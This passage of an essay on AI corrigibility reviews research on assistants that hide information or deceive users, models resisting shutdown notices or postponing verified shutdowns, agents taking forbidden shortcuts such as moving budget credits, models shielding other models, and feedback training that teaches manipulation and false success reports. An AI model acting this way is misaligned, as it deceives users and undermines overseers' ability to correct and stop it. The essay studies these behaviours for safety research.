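The planner influences her only if its plan has between 6 and 15 steps. A designer who cut the plan from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution would create the problem, and would have to cut the plan to 5 steps to remove it.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. Hudson's transformed planner maximises only its next reward, but would still convert Bob if its original task were to collect his real-time scores.

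### Hiding things from someone for her own good

Alice's judgement depends on what she sees as well as what she wants. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an assistant that shares a person's payoff exactly would ever gain by interfering with her view of the world. An assistant interferes, in their sense, when it takes one action although another would have had the same effects on the world and given her strictly more information.

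The assistant often gains by telling the user more. In one example, it tries to install CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics processors, on a remote machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs it only after a success, which raises the average to 0.5, counting failed installations as 0. The assistant therefore turns logging on, even though this exposes its own failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier work showing that an assistant trained on people's ratings can gain by hiding error messages.

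In their next example, however, the assistant hides information to help the user. She asks for a list of ten CUDA versions, of which only some are available and fewer still work with her other software. The assistant knows which ones work but can't send her a message and can only remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove every version that won't work, so that the installation succeeds whichever one she picks.

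An assistant removes lines from the user's screen both when it hides an error message and when it hides an incompatible version. The two cases differ in what the user can work out if she knows the assistant's rule. If she knows that it removes exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always a best pair of policies for the human and the assistant that avoids it. The assistant also doesn't need to remove entries if it can tell her everything it knows, without any drawback and in a form she understands. Emmons and colleagues doubt that real assistants will always meet those conditions.

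Two further cases are less comfortable, because the assistant leaves the user with less information even if she knows its rule.

In one example, the principal is about to run a command and must choose between two options, one worth 0 and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual page tells her which option is better and by how much, while a short summary tells her only which is better. She is noisily rational, so she chooses more carefully when more is at stake. With the noise parameter at 1, her average payoff is about 3.86 with the manual page and about 3.93 with the summary. She does better with the summary because she can't tell when little is at stake, so she treats every choice as worth the average of 4 and makes fewer careless mistakes.

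In the other case, the assistant wants to learn whether she prefers computers built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, so that it can choose for her later. She is choosing between two ordinary machines, and the assistant deceives her by making one look like a graphics machine. Her choice then gives it useful information about her preference. It would not need to do this if she could tell it her preference, but asking her before every decision would be tiresome.

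Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopper choosing among five products. The shopper sees half of each product's value, and the assistant, which can hide products, may see the other half. When the assistant had no information that the shopper lacked, hiding products only did harm. The more information it had, the more it gained by hiding some products. When the shopper chose almost at random, the assistant's best policy was to hide all but one product, making the choice itself.

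They suggest that systems could tell users when they withhold something and let users override that choice. Disclosure seems to separate these cases better than the formal definition does. The shortened CUDA list and the summary still help a user who knows what the assistant left out, but the false machine and the hidden error message stop working as soon as she knows about them.

This matters for correction as well as convenience. Suppose an assistant wants only what Alice wants, but expects her to misread a harmless warning and switch the assistant off. It then has a reason to leave the warning out. How good that reason is depends on how accurately the assistant models Alice and the warning, and a planner with a fault like the one in Carey's game would have the same reason to hide a real warning. Garber and colleagues note that the assistant in these examples is idealised, so the incentive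 can come from the difference in what each side sees rather than from a flaw in a particular training method.

### Which influence is legitimate

Bob's example suggests a simple rule of protecting people's original standards. Carroll and colleagues test that rule with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she endorses nudges even for times when she is too tired to want them.

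These scores are identical to Bob's. Many people would still approve of the trainer and condemn the system that converted Bob, but a rule based only on the scores must judge both cases the same way.

Averaging over the different versions of a person doesn't avoid the problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) draws on the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's argument that a rational choice gives some weight to one's past, present and expected future selves. An assistant that learns only from past preferences gives future selves no weight. Suppose the planner scores each step by both of Bob's standards and gives weight w to the conspiracy theorist's. Showing him the material then scores 200w − 100 per step and leaving him alone scores 10 − 110w, so the planner converts him if w is more than about 35%. The threshold for nudging Diana is the same. Anyone who wants the planner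 to treat Bob and Diana differently has to choose different weights for them, and averaging doesn't provide a reason for that choice.

The same paper suggests updating the assistant's model of the user quickly, to reduce lock-in. This helps if her values change on their own, but if the assistant is changing them, each update only adjusts the model to match the changes the assistant has caused.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on how little the model contains. It leaves out how the change came about, which most attempts to define legitimate influence rely on. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies people whose moral judgements shift over time, argues that an AI should treat a shift differently depending on its cause. A person's later answer may express a view she has now thought through, or it may come from paying less attention to the information in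 front of her.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion by the method of influence. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and lets people reflect, whereas manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens their capacity to reason. Under this test, feeding Bob falsehoods can count as manipulation without anyone deciding which version of Bob has the better values. The test is less useful for Derek, whose assistant might lead him into misery with honest encouragement, or for Diana, whose trainer might get her off the couch with a cheerful noise that gives her no reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar distinction and says that researchers disagree about how to apply it.

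Other definitions rely more openly on moral judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) counts an AI's influence on someone's moral judgements as distortion if they no longer reflect that person's "authentic values", which requires a way to tell which values are authentic. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) identifies manipulation by features such as concealment, exploiting a weakness and tailoring the message to one person, and asks separately whether the influence is wrong, for instance because it serves someone other than the user. Separating these questions is sensible because people can often agree that an influence was hidden while disagreeing about whether it was bad.

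*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying a preference that a system has induced is not the same as flourishing through a commitment that is informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. Requiring openness to revision is useful against lock-in because the test is whether someone could still change her mind, rather than whether she is content. But a system that can shape Alice's preferences can probably shape her reflections on them too.

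Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, offer the most detailed recent proposal. They consider ParetoUD too conservative and regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable. Their planner may influence people within five limits:

- It must not create too much conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
- She must largely endorse the course of events when she looks back on it.
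- Her preferences may differ only so much from what they would have been under a baseline policy, both at each step and in total.
- Her factual errors about matters that shape her preferences must not be expected to grow.
- The less certain the planner is about what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

These limits can give different results for Bob and Diana. Bob endorses his conversion afterwards, so requiring his later approval wouldn't protect him, but the plan still fails because it increases his factual errors. Diana's nudge doesn't change her beliefs, so it doesn't fail for that reason. Alice's hotel bookings are a harder case because she believes nothing false and is happy with every booking. Only the cap on total change could stop Rob, and the designer chooses both the size of that cap and the baseline. Kanwal and Tran say the baseline might be minimal intervention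 in one setting and a human tutor in another. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong where someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, and that designers have to decide which changes count as improvements to settle such cases.

Rules about how a planner may influence its principal can therefore exclude much of the worst influence, such as lies, concealment and attacks on a person's ability to think, on grounds that people with very different values could accept. They can't settle whether Derek should write poetry or how much Alice's tastes may drift. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory that answers such questions.

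One option is to let people say which influence they want. Diana could tell the trainer on a good day to keep nudging her on bad ones. But such permission can conflict with later correction. Carroll and colleagues open their paper with a woman, also called Alice, who asks her assistant for help with her health and tells it to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant must either override her present instruction or make her earlier request useless. A designer could let the earlier request govern food orders but not the off switch, so that she could always stop the assistant and order dinner herself.

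## Whether trained systems behave like these planners

Rob has a target, a set of beliefs and a rule for choosing because its inventors wrote them down. Engineers build current AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers in a neural network until its outputs score well in training, and nobody writes in a goal. The theorems about Rob apply to such a system only if training happens to produce something that works like Rob.

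### A search that could take a new target

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes the kind of network to which arguments about these planners would apply most directly. It assumes that the network has an internal concept matching the intended target, such as what the user intends, and that it solves problems with a general search that can take any target. Engineers who could locate both would make that concept the target of the search. They would no longer have to worry that training had instilled some other goal, though they would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth wouldn't try this on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

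A network like this would be a planner in the full sense. If engineers set its goal to "what Alice wants", its search would include plans that keep the switch out of her reach, and it would choose one whenever it scored best, even if nobody had trained it to resist.

Replacing the target might also leave some subgoals in place. Fast searches rely on rules of thumb. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit is a useful guide wherever the exit is. Wentworth suggests that subgoals that help with almost any goal may be stored in the same way, as rules about the environment that don't depend on the target. If "stay switched on" were one of these rules, it would remain after the target changed.

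Commenters doubt that the systems people worry about will contain such a search. One points out that a model can't compare 10^100 plans with 10^15 operations. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of its skill lies in generating those plans, and changing the final comparison may have little effect. Another notes that the search in the chess program Stockfish could in principle pursue any goal, but its rules for judging positions and its endgame tables are only useful for winning. Someone who wanted Stockfish to keep as many pawns as possible would have to rebuild most of those rules and tables.

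Wentworth replies that people take on new targets all the time. For example, an employee can find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and then get books shipped abroad by Christmas. He concedes that most people seldom use this ability and act mostly out of habit. If networks are similar, engineers would find it harder to install a deference target, but a network would also be less likely to work out the case against shutdown on its own.

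### Plans inside networks

Researchers have tried to settle this by examining and altering the internal workings of networks. In the most recent attempt, *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Davaripour (2026) asked a very small language model to choose between accepting a shutdown and leaving the process running. He then shifted the model's internal activity in a direction calculated to favour stopping. Across 136 shutdown scenarios that he had not used to fit the method, this changed four answers from continuing to stopping. Each of the four changed in only one of the two orders in which the options were presented. Nothing in the experiment indicates that the model's answers came from a goal.

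Rhyming verse gives better evidence of planning, because making the second line rhyme requires thinking ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that in the larger models of three families, they could read the coming rhyme from the network's activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new lines took the substituted rhyme. In every other model they tested, including one with 70 billion parameters, the swap had almost no effect. Those models held the information at the line break but chose the rhyme using the last word of the first line, so finding a plan in a network doesn't establish that the network uses it.

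Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter test. An internal representation counts as a plan only if it makes the model produce a later word and also shapes the words leading up to it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", for example, a representation of "accountant" would also have to make the model write "an" first. Of the Qwen-3 models whose internals they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, planned this way consistently. Suppressing its representation of the planned word made "an" less likely. When completing couplets, the models often picked a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

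The most detailed account of a learned search comes from a study of a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that the network had learned a planning procedure without being given one. It draws paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and abandons those that run into walls. When the researchers edited the stored paths, the network made the move they had chosen 88% of the time. They also strengthened the connections that extend a path, which let the network solve a 40-by-40 puzzle even though it had been trained only on 10-by-10 ones.

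These experiments show that training can produce planning and that researchers can sometimes redirect a plan. But they change only a word or a move. None replaces the goal of a general search, and the Sokoban network had only one goal. The experiments make Wentworth's picture more credible, but they don't show that any language model fits it.

### Models facing a shutdown notice

Most of the evidence comes from watching what models do. Thorstad reports the figures from an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the researchers told the models that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

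When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction added that it should comply even if this interfered with its current task. The rate fell to 2% when Grok 4 was told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Thorstad finds the original result unsurprising, because the models had a task and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. The coffee-fetching planner was in the same position. The prompt instruction that worked on Grok 4 was much like the strict priority for shutdown that Benavoli and colleagues recommend, so the result gives some support to the view that correctability needs its own safeguard. The support is limited because a safeguard written into a prompt still depends on the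 model interpreting and weighing it correctly.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reported in 2025 that clearer instructions could eliminate resistance to shutdown. The researchers rebuilt an earlier version of the experiment and counted a run of Gemini 2.5 Pro as compliant only if the model immediately took the step that would shut it down.

| Condition | Immediate compliance by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
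|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown comes before the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions. The researchers concluded that the models had received two conflicting instructions with no clear priority between them. They don't claim their wording would work everywhere, and the clarified prompts from Schlatter's group worked less well even in DeepMind's version of the test.

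In the discussion below the post, one commenter rejects ambiguity as the explanation and argues that the models saw that avoiding shutdown would help them finish, but gave more weight to an explicit order once they had one. Another replies that this is only narrow instrumental reasoning about a task the model has just been given, and is not evidence of a general tendency to preserve itself. The first commenter answers that the general tendency is just this narrow reasoning repeated across many tasks.

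These explanations are compatible. An unclear instruction can explain why a model treated solving the maths problems as its goal, and the incentive can explain why it then treated shutdown as an obstacle. The last row of the table fits both explanations, since a planner that has already delivered the coffee gains nothing by cutting the wire. But that row counts against the idea that models value survival for its own sake.

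The experiment is some evidence against the view that uncertainty about the user's preferences is enough to make a system accept shutdown. Gemini was apparently unsure what its user wanted, and the shutdown notice was evidence about that, but it usually didn't stop straight away unless the user had told it in advance to allow a shutdown. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply under the original instructions, it considered in its reasoning whether the notice was part of the puzzle. Carey's faulty planner similarly explained away its shutdown order. The experiment doesn't refute the off-switch theorem, because the theorem assumes a planner whose goal is already the user's utility, and nobody has shown that Gemini has that goal.

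Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will, but he denies that we can learn much about catastrophes from this. He notes that nothing harmful depended on the maths problems, the results come from a single task, the resistance that persisted despite instructions was mostly in Grok 4, and DeepMind's clarifications removed it in the models DeepMind tested. This seems a fair reading of the evidence at the time, though later tests have weakened his point about Grok 4.

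### Stopping for the right person

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents working on software tasks. Thornley, whose theorems concern the shutdown button, is a coauthor. The team tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for 63,000 tests in all. The agents could ask for a check on whether a request came from the trusted operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' conversations.

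The next table covers the harder benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2. The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers hid a fake shutdown request in a file or query result that the agent read. The agent was supposed to ignore the request and keep working.

| Model | Didn't comply, check available | Didn't comply, no check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
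| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Grok 4's successor is now among the more compliant models, while three others resist more often. A single company's training doesn't explain the pattern.

Much of the resistance seems to come from doubt about who is asking. In 39% of the non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench 2, the model called the request suspicious, and for most models the rate rose sharply when they had no way to check. Doubt about what a person wants was supposed to make a planner defer more, but doubt about whether a message comes from that person makes it defer less, as it did when Rob's microphone might have garbled Alice's "yes". Making a model stop for any message wouldn't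 solve this, since anyone who can get text into a file could then stop it.

This doubt can't explain every refusal. In the developers' conversations, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the request. Kimi K3, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because its fix was finished but not yet submitted. The agent had understood an authentic order and weighed it against the task, which looks like the effect of an incentive and supports the case for a separate safeguard.

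The tests cover only what an agent does after a request arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would count as fully compliant. They also tested only goals given to the agents in the conversation. Neither this study nor the maths experiments varied how much a model had learned about its user's wishes, so neither tests the claim that deference ends with learning.

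### Incentives and habits

Researchers can test whether a model is following an incentive by changing only how useful a forbidden action is. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) did this in *Instrumental Choices* with seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, an agent must keep a cloud service within its budget and can take credits from another team without approval. Three of the others involve shutdown or maintenance controls. Ten models took the shortcut, or something close to it, in 86 of 1,680 runs, about 5%. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

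| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Same, but success described as critical | 4 |
| Rules about the shortcut left vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

The two rows on permitted shortcuts are the best evidence here that models respond to an incentive. Models have the same permission to take the shortcut in both, but they almost never take it when it no longer helps. In the last row, models break rules far more often when they can't finish the task otherwise. When the official procedure was blocked in the budget task, one model moved the credits and said that the finance department would reconcile them later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

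Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users. In most cases the model tried the official procedure first and took the shortcut only when that stalled. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models on three blocked tasks, a reminder of the policy reduced the runs that used a shortcut from 13 of 18 to 4. A planner that had already weighed the policy would have had little reason to change its plan when reminded of it.

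A prompt's wording can also create the incentive that researchers report. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when prompts didn't stress the goal's importance. Dawn Song, a computer scientist whose team reported models protecting other models from shutdown, told the magazine that her prompts contained no such language. A model's incentive to finish its own task explains that behaviour less easily, because the model facing shutdown was a different one.

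Self-preserving behavior may also be a habit learned in training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers fine-tuned to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. In each training example, a single exchange, the model argued against shutdown by citing losses such as unfinished work and accumulated context. The researchers then tested the models in 36 scenarios, with conversations of up to eight turns, and a judge scored self-preserving reasoning or actions from 1 to 10. One conversation scored 8 because the model argued clearly for its own continuation, although it neither refused nor deceived anyone.

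These models had learned to give the same reasons a planner would give. So when an agent in another experiment mentions unfinished work, it may have calculated that it would lose something if shut down, or it may be repeating an argument from its training data. Varying what the agent stands to gain, as *Instrumental Choices* did, distinguishes between these explanations much better than asking the agent why it acted.

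### Training on users' approval

Shutdown tests don't measure whether a system will manipulate the person it serves. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They used reinforcement learning to train language models on ratings from simulated users, in settings that included a therapy chatbot and a booking assistant. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when that earned better ratings. For example, the booking assistant learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

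The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible to such tactics. The models learned to recognise and mislead those users while treating everyone else properly, so an overseer who sampled conversations at random would mostly have seen good behaviour. Extra safety training, and a second model that filtered out bad responses during training, helped in some settings but backfired in others, and sometimes they only made the manipulation subtler.

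This behaviour follows an incentive, but the model need not have calculated that incentive itself. Training sampled many responses and reinforced those that users rewarded. This could give a network a habit of flattering a certain kind of user without any plan to win approval. The harm to the user is the same, and it matches what the theory of influenceable preferences and riggable learning predicts when people's reactions define success. But a planner with approval as its goal would search for new ways to get it in situations unlike its training, whereas a habit might not carry over.

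Trained models can mislead real people too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human-style approval, then asked people with limited time to judge the answers. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

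In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it had become excessively flattering. The company later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Its usual pre-release tests had not caught the problem. The incident makes it hard to dismiss the simulated results as an artefact of invented users, although it was not a controlled experiment.

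All of these systems had Alice's approval as their target rather than her true preferences, so the results don't count against the view that uncertainty about preferences is enough. They do show how easily developers can train on the wrong target while believing that they are serving the user. A safeguard that relied on the user to notice the problem would have failed the users who most needed it.

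### Whether networks maximise expected utility

The planners in the models all choose by expected utility. According to *The Veto Variable*, this requires a system to be able to rank any two outcomes, without its rankings ever going in a circle. The rankings must also vary smoothly with the probabilities and stay the same when both options are mixed with an equal chance of some third outcome. Training doesn't directly enforce any of these conditions. Clark considers it an open question whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as a loss at all.

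Any behaviour maximises a utility function that gives 1 to what the system did and 0 to everything else, so we learn nothing from saying that a network must be maximising something. A utility function is informative only if it also predicts what the system will do next. Clark makes the related point that formal measures of goal-directedness can show that behaviour comes close to maximising some function, but not that the function is the system's own goal.

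By that standard, the experimental results are mixed. The coffee-fetcher had more reason to disable its switch when its task was more valuable. In *Instrumental Choices*, describing success as critical made no difference, although making the shortcut useless did. Perhaps the models didn't believe the description, or perhaps they respond to whether an action helps but not to how much it helps. In the developers' conversations in *ShutdownMod*, Qwen failed to comply with 18% of plain requests to stop, three times its average across all six kinds of request. A planner could have reasons to treat the wordings differently, but a pattern-matching system could also treat them differently.

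A 2023 theoretical result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, described by Thorstad, tries to avoid assuming that anyone knows the system's goal. It supposes that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that would have performed perfectly in training. The agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or continue to a state that it can keep returning to. For every goal that favours shutdown, there is another that fits the training equally well but swaps the values of those two outcomes, and a patient agent with that goal will stay on. If there are more states of this kind, most of the possible goals favour staying on.

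Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because it implies that training teaches an agent nothing about unfamiliar cases. Under that assumption, a model that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be no less likely to steal an albino one. Real networks generalise much better than that, and a model trained to honour shutdown requests in many settings will probably honour them in similar new ones. This counters the theorem, but it doesn't establish how a model will treat a shutdown request unlike any in its training.

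If networks aren't expected-utility maximisers, the formal case for each of the three views is weaker. Rob's reasons to wait for Alice and to stop waiting both came from calculations, and a network that makes neither calculation may still wait or stop waiting out of habit. This may not last. The commenter who disputed DeepMind's diagnosis expects instrumental reasoning to grow stronger as companies train models on longer tasks, because a system that ignored useful subgoals would do badly at them. The low rates of resistance in 2026 don't contradict that forecast, since *Instrumental Choices* used short tasks and *ShutdownMod* recorded only an agent's immediate response.
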